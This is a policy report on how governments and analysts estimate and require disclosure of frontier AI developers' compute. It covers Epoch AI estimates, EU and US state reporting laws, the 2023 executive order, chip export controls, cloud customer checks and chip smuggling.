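SpaceXAI's compute use will be harder to estimate for 2026 because SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent others to Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Memphis data centers, but only around 1.1 million were available to its own laboratory.

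### The share of world compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The September medians, which add up to about 6.15 million H100e, provide a way to test that. The result depends on how long chips take to start running after their sale:

- One quarter: 6.15 million of 16 million H100e, or 38%
- Two quarters: 5.7 million of 12 million H100e, or 47%

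The five developers' total is lower in the second case because a longer delay also reduces the number of chips running at Google and Meta. Dividing the unadjusted 6.15 million by 12 million would overstate their share, at 51%, because only the world total would reflect the longer delay.

Assuming a delay of one quarter, the finding that the five developers account for less than half of the world's AI compute is fairly secure. They would need 30% more compute than the median estimates to reach half. Counting chips missing from the sales data would lower their share further.

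With a delay of two quarters, small changes in definition can overturn the result. Counting the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter (about 440,000 H100e), which would raise the share from 47% to 51%. Including the leading Chinese developers, or the laboratories at Amazon and Microsoft, would also raise it. The finding covers only five companies, so a government interested in all advanced AI development would need a broader count.

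The estimate may also be out of date. The five developers' combined compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If both continued at that pace in 2026, a 38% share of the world's compute would grow to about 51% by the end of the year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

### Research, training and inference

A safety regulator may care more about what developers do with their chips than about how many they have. The public evidence on this comes mostly from spending figures. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, around half of its total compute spending, and the rest on inference. Epoch AI estimates that research took a larger share in 2024, and that most of that research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models.

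Inference's share of spending can differ from its share of compute because some hardware costs less to use. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its models on premium hardware and handles high-volume requests on cheaper infrastructure. If an H100e-hour cost 25% less for inference than for research, and each got half of the money, inference would get 57% of the compute.

Anthropic spent a larger share of its compute budget on research. Its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The SpaceX prospectus gave only year-on-year increases in the infrastructure and cloud computing costs of its AI business, which in 2025 were $1.44 billion for research and $412 million for serving users. These figures also cover the social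 network X, so they are a poor guide to SpaceXAI alone.

Even with a perfect split, a regulator would be far from knowing which models a company had trained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100 chips for research and development at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, that much compute could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in some AI laws, in a little over three days. Over a year, the company's total would be the same whether it used that compute for about 110 such runs, one run 110 times as large, or thousands of small experiments.

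### Training compute of individual models

Developers could settle how much compute they use by publishing the amount behind each model, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Nine of these concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, the compute provider, how the developer divides compute among its teams, energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

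| Developer | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each scored only one point, for disclosing that they used their own machines. Only IBM and Writer published the compute for a final training run, and both sell mainly to businesses and train comparatively small models. IBM put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. OpenAI spent about 800 times as much on research compute in 2025.

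The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, some of the others were stricter, and the set of companies had changed. But some developers clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Only seven companies agreed to report on themselves in 2025, down from 14 a year earlier.

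The index dates from when the developers' main models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and companies may have changed their practice since. Gaps in Epoch AI's data suggest that the problem continued. Epoch AI had found that the compute used to train the largest language models was growing four- to fivefold a year, but by May 2026 it had only limited data after early 2025 for closed models, which their developers do not release for download.

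Without such disclosures, outsiders may have to guess a developer's compute use from the size of its clusters, and their guesses can be far off. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training in late 2024. It later disclosed that it had trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest announced model of 2025, on 32,000 H100s. An official who assumed the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips about threefold.

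### What depends on OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI has been unusually open about its total compute but has published almost nothing about the compute behind each model. It had no legal duty to publish the gigawatt figures, which appeared in an article promoting its business. If it stopped publishing them, analysts would lose the only consistent series of power figures for a frontier developer, which is the best evidence of how fast such a company's compute grows. They would have to rely on the spending method, whose interval for the end of 2025 is about 35% wider. The spending figures came from press reports, which could also stop.

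Losing OpenAI's figures would also affect estimates for other developers. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's Nvidia chips have the same mix of generations as in its OpenAI model, and it takes its figure for Anthropic's power from OpenAI's memo. OpenAI and Anthropic together make up nearly half of the five developers' estimated compute, and that share depends mainly on figures from OpenAI. Epoch AI also compares Google's research spending with OpenAI's to judge whether its estimate for Google DeepMind is plausible.

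Published accounts will replace some of this evidence as AI developers list on the stock market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027, after which it would have to publish quarterly accounts that give analysts reliable figures for its costs. Disclosing the number of gigawatts would probably remain voluntary, as it is for chip counts, which listed companies already leave out.

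## Reports that laws require from AI developers

Governments can require companies to report instead of relying on voluntary figures such as OpenAI's. The EU and three American states now have laws that use training compute to determine which AI developers must give information to the authorities. But only the EU's law requires developers to record how much compute they used, and none of the four laws produces a regular count of AI chips.

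### The argument for monitoring

Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early case for state monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI was changing too quickly for ordinary lawmaking to keep up. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials would notice new dangers early. The proposal was about AI in general rather than compute.

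Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to compute in 2024. They describe four ways to give governments a better view of AI development:

- estimating developers' capabilities from public information about compute
- requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report the compute used for training
- setting up an international register of AI chips
- checking what kind of work chips are doing without exposing the customer's data

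Training reports would mainly show use, while a chip register would show ownership. Either could show growth if companies had to update it regularly. The paper doesn't recommend any of the four, because its authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which were desirable. It also warns that reporting could leak commercial secrets, threaten privacy and encourage companies to evade the rules.

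### The 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act. This law of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report:

- **Training runs:** Developers had to report current and planned training of powerful models. Until Commerce set a better definition, this meant runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report their security measures, who held the finished model and how it did in safety tests.
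- **Clusters:** Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The cluster reports would have formed a register of the largest AI supercomputers, including those whose owners trained no models. But the threshold was very high, equal to about 100,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed or about 50,000 at its 8-bit speed. The order did not specify which speed to use. The leading known machine in June 2024 had about 25,000 H100s, so no known machine qualified at either speed. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips and was well above the threshold.

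A company could also have owned many chips without reporting any. Ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s would each have stayed under the threshold, although together they would have had twice as many chips as Colossus.

The reporting thresholds for training runs and computing clusters did not match. At 40% utilization, 25,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. The developer would have had to report that run, even though the cluster itself was too small to require a report from its owner.

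### What the Commerce Department collected

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also handles export controls, issued a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models the order covered. Under the Defense Production Act, a company that willfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risked up to a year in prison. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

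In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the single survey with regular reports. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2024), each company above either threshold would email BIS every quarter, covering the past quarter and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. That would have let officials distinguish it from a company that was ignoring the rule.

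The proposal required less information about compute than the order behind it. BIS's questions had to cover training activities, ownership and protection of the finished models, safety tests and other safety information. They did not have to cover the location or computing power of clusters, though BIS could ask about them.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is strangely wide, given that BIS had sent out a compulsory survey eight months earlier. BIS may have wanted to avoid revealing the answers, or the survey may not have established the number.

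President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The Federal Register notice mentions only one survey, and the quarterly reports never began. Outsiders don't know how many companies answered or what they wrote about their clusters, because the Defense Production Act bars publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The survey went to developers, so a cloud company that owned a large cluster but built no models might never have received it. At best, BIS has partial data from early 2024 and none from later.

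### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, except some openly released ones, to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

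In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts two ways of estimating the compute:

- From the hardware: number of chips × running time × rated speed × utilization
- From the model: about 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published both counts for its V3 model in December 2024. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, which is smaller than the error in most outside estimates by a wide margin.

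The Act therefore gives regulators good information about one use of compute, the training of particular models. It doesn't require a developer to list all the chips it owns or rents, and a company that only owns data centers has nothing to report. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation, but the public doesn't see it. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as having systemic risk, but the list doesn't show how much compute each one took.

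The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so until then the Commission can enforce these duties only for newer models.

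### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

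Developers don't have to state the amount of compute in any of these documents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, and finds their transparency reports largely similar. Its examples of what the federal reports would contain include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not training compute. When a company publishes a framework under SB 53, readers can infer that it has probably started a training run above 10²⁶ operations, but not how far above.

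Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services one regular report, normally every three months, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. The law doesn't require them to include a chip count, though one would fit easily into the same report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has also opened registration for these developers, which will give it a list of the companies without an inventory of their computing hardware.

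Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor inside a company is more likely than a state office to notice something the company failed to report. But the audits are about safety and would produce compute figures only if the auditor needed them for that purpose.

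| Law | Who owns the chips | How developers use compute | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Training compute of each documented model | Only for documented models |
| California SB 53 | No | Only that a developer passed 10²⁶ | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only that a developer is large enough to be covered | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Only that a developer is large enough to be covered | No |

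### Notices about models and regular returns

A company files a notice when something happens, such as a training run passing a threshold, but it files a statistical return on a fixed date and answers the same questions every time, even if nothing has changed. Governments use returns to measure employment and electricity. Under all four laws, a model or an incident triggers most of the reports, and these reports can't show how fast compute is growing.

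Imagine two companies that each have 100,000 H100s at the end of 2026 and have trained one model above 10²⁶ operations that year:

| | Chips, end of 2026 | Chips, end of 2027 | Notices in 2026 | Notices in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Company B | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose Company A triples its compute and uses it to train one larger model, while Company B adds no compute but trains three models, which is feasible because 100,000 H100s can complete each run in about a month. An official who counted notices would wrongly conclude that A's compute had not changed and B's had tripled. Comparing the number of chips each company reported in two annual returns would show the actual change.

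The number of notices also depends on the threshold. In 2024, BIS wrote that 10²⁶ operations was more than all or virtually all models in use had required. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough research compute to finish a run that size in a little over three days. More companies will pass a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper, but if regulators raise it, companies will drop out of the records while their compute is still growing.

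The EU's documentation is more useful than a bare notice because it includes a compute figure. With enough of these figures, the AI Office could track the training compute of the largest models over time. The figures would still not cover experiments, abandoned runs and inference, which together take up most of a developer's compute.

### Proposals from 2026

Much of what American officials have recently obtained from AI developers is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six AI companies had signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for compulsory independent audits.

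Voluntary disclosure can still show what is practical to report. In September, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety research in a sample week in July, or about 12% if only AI-driven research is counted. Anthropic can evidently track its compute by purpose, but one week of data from one company can't establish a trend. 吕 also reports Anthropic's caution that comparing laboratories would require common methods and outside checks.

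Several federal proposals would require some disclosure from AI developers. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. A House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), would have the commission set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. These rules would apply to the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

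OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then stop states from setting their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress only copied the state rules, federal law would also lack a requirement to report chip counts.

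Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed its own disclosure rules in October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the rules would give the government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The group had proposed something similar in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under the August plan, developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year would file confidential reports every quarter and report important changes within four business days. The government would publish an annual summary of all the companies' reports.

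These filings would be true returns, but they would cover how far AI has automated AI research, not compute. There is good reason to require them, because CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that evidence on such automation depends almost entirely on patchy voluntary releases, and that the transparency laws passed so far don't focus on it. Compute would be a natural addition, since a regulator that knows AI agents do a quarter of a company's research would also want to know how many chips those agents use.

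In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) make the proposal closest to a compute register. Each AI company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry would record the type of chip, the purpose of the work and the model involved. The company would publish the share of compute that went to each purpose, and auditors would check the records.

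Governments would learn far more about how companies use their compute from such a database than from any law in force. But the published shares alone would not show growth. A company that kept research at 20% of its compute while tripling its chips would triple its research compute without changing the published figure. A government would also need each company's total compute and the names of the cloud companies that own the chips.

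A register could also start with infrastructure instead of developers. A summary on Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Research* page notes that the US does not formally treat AI as critical infrastructure, so the sector lacks the "asset mapping" that comes with that status. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that OpenAI promised in November to publish construction plans and to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials, except to protect sensitive details. It also asked lawmakers to limit such agreements across the industry. These measures would help officials and researchers who look for data centers in permit files, but would not reveal which chips were inside.

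### Secrecy and cost

Companies object that chip counts are trade secrets. A competitor could use them to estimate when a company's next model will be ready or how much it can spend on research. An enemy could use a list of cluster locations to choose targets. In 2024, BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

Companies may overstate the value of their secrets. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading developers probably already know one another's technical progress in broad terms, and points out that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020. This argument is fairly persuasive for industry-wide trends, but much less so for the number of chips at a given site, which cloud companies would not reveal even to friendly researchers.

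A government can protect companies' figures by collecting them in confidence and publishing only totals, as the Energy Information Administration plans to do with its data center survey. But totals offer less protection when few companies report. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. If the total covered the five developers in Epoch AI's dataset, OpenAI could subtract its own compute and SpaceXAI's, which is largely public, leaving a combined figure for the other three. A statistical agency could reduce this risk by publishing ranges or including smaller developers in the total. These measures don't prevent individual reports from being leaked or stolen.

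Part of the complaint about cost is that there are too many different rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues that a patchwork of regulations is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and calls for a single federal law. Companies do face different deadlines for reporting the same kind of incident, with 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

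A single report on compute should take a company much less work than BIS's quarterly reports. BIS estimated that those would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. BIS's questions went well beyond compute, and a company already knows how many chips it has bought or rented because it has to pay for them.

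### Checking the figures

A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report less compute than it used. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold, and the regulator knows that the run used 50,000 H100s for 90 days. At their full rated speed, those chips would have performed about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. The report implies a utilization of 21%, about half the usual level. Equipment failures could explain such a low figure, so it doesn't prove that the company lied, but it would justify asking for the machine's logs.

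A regulator can check a developer's report only if it has information from someone else. One option that Sastry and colleagues describe would provide this by requiring both cloud companies and developers to report training compute. To mislead the regulator, the two would have to agree on a false figure, and the cloud company would also have to make its bills match. No cloud company can report on a developer that owns its data centers, but the regulator can still use sales records and electricity data to judge whether the developer's total is plausible.

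Figures on how a company divides its compute are harder to verify, because the same chips can train a model at one time and serve customers at another. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, but this is their own estimate, and the system would need close access to company records.

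Governments may also lack the staff for such checks. In August, the Institute for Progress recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. The major cloud companies' capital spending is nearly that much every hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the government could maintain enough expertise but probably couldn't examine every developer continuously, so private auditors might have to help. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee independent auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

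Checking a chip count takes much less expertise than judging whether a model is dangerous. It is closer to an ordinary audit of equipment and invoices, so a statistics or tax office could do much of it with some technical help.

### What the thresholds miss

Critics of compute thresholds point out that a model can be powerful without passing one. DeepSeek-V3 competed with the leading models of its time, but its training used about a thirtieth of the compute in the American threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same performance with less compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls compute "an imperfect proxy for capability" for this reason. It wants regulators to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition that reflects what models can do. The EU already partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model as a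 systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training-compute thresholds also leave out most of the compute used after a model is finished. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model with further training. It doesn't count inference, the compute a model uses to answer customers, although using more of it on a hard problem can produce better answers. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on inference in 2025, and almost none of that would have counted toward a training threshold.

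Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers, rather than individual models, for review. It argues that the abilities of today's systems come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and compute. This is also a reason to require a report from every company that owns or rents more than a set number of chips. Such a rule would cover an efficient developer with a large stock of chips even if none of its models passed 10²⁶ operations, and it would count chips used for inference.

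A company with only a few chips could still escape the survey, so the threshold would have to be fairly low. The survey could remain manageable, because the planned federal energy survey, Form EIA-872, also has a low threshold and the government expects only 1,400 respondents.

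## Records from export controls and checks on cloud customers

The US government already gets detailed information about some chips without surveying their owners, because sellers need a license to export them. License applications must name the chip, the quantity, the buyer, the final user and the destination. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, uses this information to decide whether a sale would endanger national security. The applications also show who is about to own advanced chips and where.

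A license only permits a sale, and the seller may ship fewer chips than it allows, or none. Exporters report shipments in a separate database, the Automated Export System. An official would have to match the license records with the shipment reports to count the chips that reached a country.

### Sales to China

Until January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused applications to sell chips as fast as Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth.

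The speed limit is 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American export rules use. A chip's TPP is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H200 and H100 are both rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system is about 2.5 times as fast, which puts it well over the limit.

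In return for a chance at a license, the applicant has to give BIS:

- the number of chips of the same model that it has shipped to customers in the United States
- evidence that exports of the model to China and Macau will stay below half of those American shipments, measured in TPP
- the recipient's physical security measures and its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are meant to keep military users and other banned parties off the machines
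- a list of intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia or six other places, or have a parent company there
- confirmation from an independent American laboratory that the chips perform as described

The first item is useful because a single application to export H200s gives BIS the American total for that model, while Epoch AI has to estimate Nvidia's unit sales from revenue and uncertain prices. But the total doesn't show which American companies bought the chips, and BIS gets no such figure for the faster chips that the hyperscalers now buy, because those don't qualify.

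Because of the 50% cap, publishing either country's figure would also reveal something about the other's. If exporters had shipped 400,000 H200s to China under the rule, for example, American customers would have had to receive at least 800,000.

The laboratory test is better evidence of what the chips are than of how many there are, because the laboratory is allowed to test just a sample from each batch. The law firm Baker McKenzie connects the new policy to a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Chips that take this route should have an import record, a test certificate and an export record, which officials can compare.

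The list of cloud customers is the only part of the application that shows who will use the chips. The exporter has to get the names from the recipient, though, and they are the customers the recipient intends to serve at the time of the application. BIS reserves the right to check the applicant's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but inspecting a data center in China is much harder than inspecting one in the United States.

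BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate can hardly include the time to collect shipment figures and customer lists.

### Chinese companies outside China and the AI Diffusion Rule

Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a license to supply AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. The requirement covers any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. For about a year, some sellers were unsure whether the requirement still applied.

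The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on January 15, 2025. It would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for small quantities and for approved data center companies. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the US and certain allied countries could have obtained a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world, and other companies could have obtained authorization for specified locations.

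Such a system would have produced something close to an international register of new AI chips, at least for large buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced at the time that companies had 120 days to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the deadline, in an announcement that the law firm Pillsbury dates to May 13, 2025. A planned replacement reached White House review in February 2026, but BIS withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

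The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS answered on May 31 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses in the meantime, and that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

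Whoever is right about the law, the records may be incomplete, because a seller that believed it needed no license would not have applied for one. An official who saw few applications for sales to Chinese-owned buyers in that period couldn't tell whether the buyers had bought less or the sellers had stopped applying. The guidance doesn't fill this gap, because it allows genuine data center operators to keep using the chips they have without declaring them.

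### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. ByteDance could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought, and the rental created no license record.

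The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a U.S. arms embargo). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day the Federal Register published it, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

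The threshold is quite low:

- In H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips
- In GB200 chips, at about 40,000 TPP each: 300 chips

At 1,453 watts per chip, 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, close to the 1-megawatt threshold of the planned federal energy survey. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but only about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. The rule should therefore cover almost any cluster on which a Chinese developer could train a competitive model in a reasonable time. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia exceed the rule's threshold by a factor of more than 100.

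Operators can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. A data center that bought its chips for local customers also needs a license once it starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, even if it bought the chips secondhand. An ordinary export file describes the buyer's plans on one date, so this continuing requirement could make the records much more useful for tracking who uses the chips.

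The rule has produced little data so far. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Some may end the service instead, and the government would then have no license file for the chips.

The U.S. chip rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies and online shops. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the computing must serve only that purpose, and the company must meet reporting requirements. The exemption could cover a lot of compute, since ByteDance's apps depend on recommender systems. The same chips could also train a language model.

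### Monthly reports from five countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. American-owned companies can receive chips there without a license if the required reports are filed, but sources differ on who files them. Stan says the exempt companies file monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the reports come from whoever exports or transfers the chips.

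The reports' content depends on who files them, because a seller knows what it shipped, while the owner knows whether the chips are running and in which building. Monthly reports from either would show who owns the chips and how their number grows. None of the state AI laws requires regular figures on chips, so the best official data on the hyperscalers' hardware may soon be the series covering Southeast Asia and Brazil.

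Data centers, chip factories and exporters also have to check whether companies from D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control their customers. This can be difficult when a holding company is in a place like the Cayman Islands, as with Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia. A broader ownership rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the rule's suspension until January 10, 2027.

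### Customers of data centers in the United States

Export controls are of little help with chips that stay in the United States. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia, nobody exports a chip, so the seller has no reason to apply for a license.

BIS tried to cover such rentals in January 2024, when it proposed KYC rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records such as names, addresses and sources of payment, and tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS has not finished the rule. Its legal basis included both an order on cloud customers and cybercrime from President Trump's first term and the 2023 executive order that he later revoked.

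The proposal would have given the government information about how compute is used that it can't get from sales or electricity records. But it covered only foreign customers, so the reports would not have included OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent far more compute than any foreign customer is known to.

### Proposals to verify where chips are

An export file shows where a chip was supposed to go. To find out where it is now, a government could require the chip to answer messages from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. The method can confirm that a chip is still in the region, but it doesn't identify the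 building or the user.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". Senator Tom Cotton quoted this line in a letter to the commerce secretary that October. Cotton (2025) proposed testing such features on chips bound for Malaysia and giving these shipments faster customs clearance as a reward.

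In May 2025, Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported advanced chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Like the data center reporting bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Morrison Foerster lists the main changes in the November rule, and none of them requires location verification.

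Nvidia has objected to proposals for remote controls in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. This is a serious objection to a switch that can turn a chip off, but a weaker one to location checks, which only require the chip to reply to a message. However, a missing reply could mean that the owner had disconnected the chip, that it had failed, or that it was still in a box.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

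Smuggled chips have no license, so outsiders have to estimate their number from court cases, press reports and sellers' claims. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, did this in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

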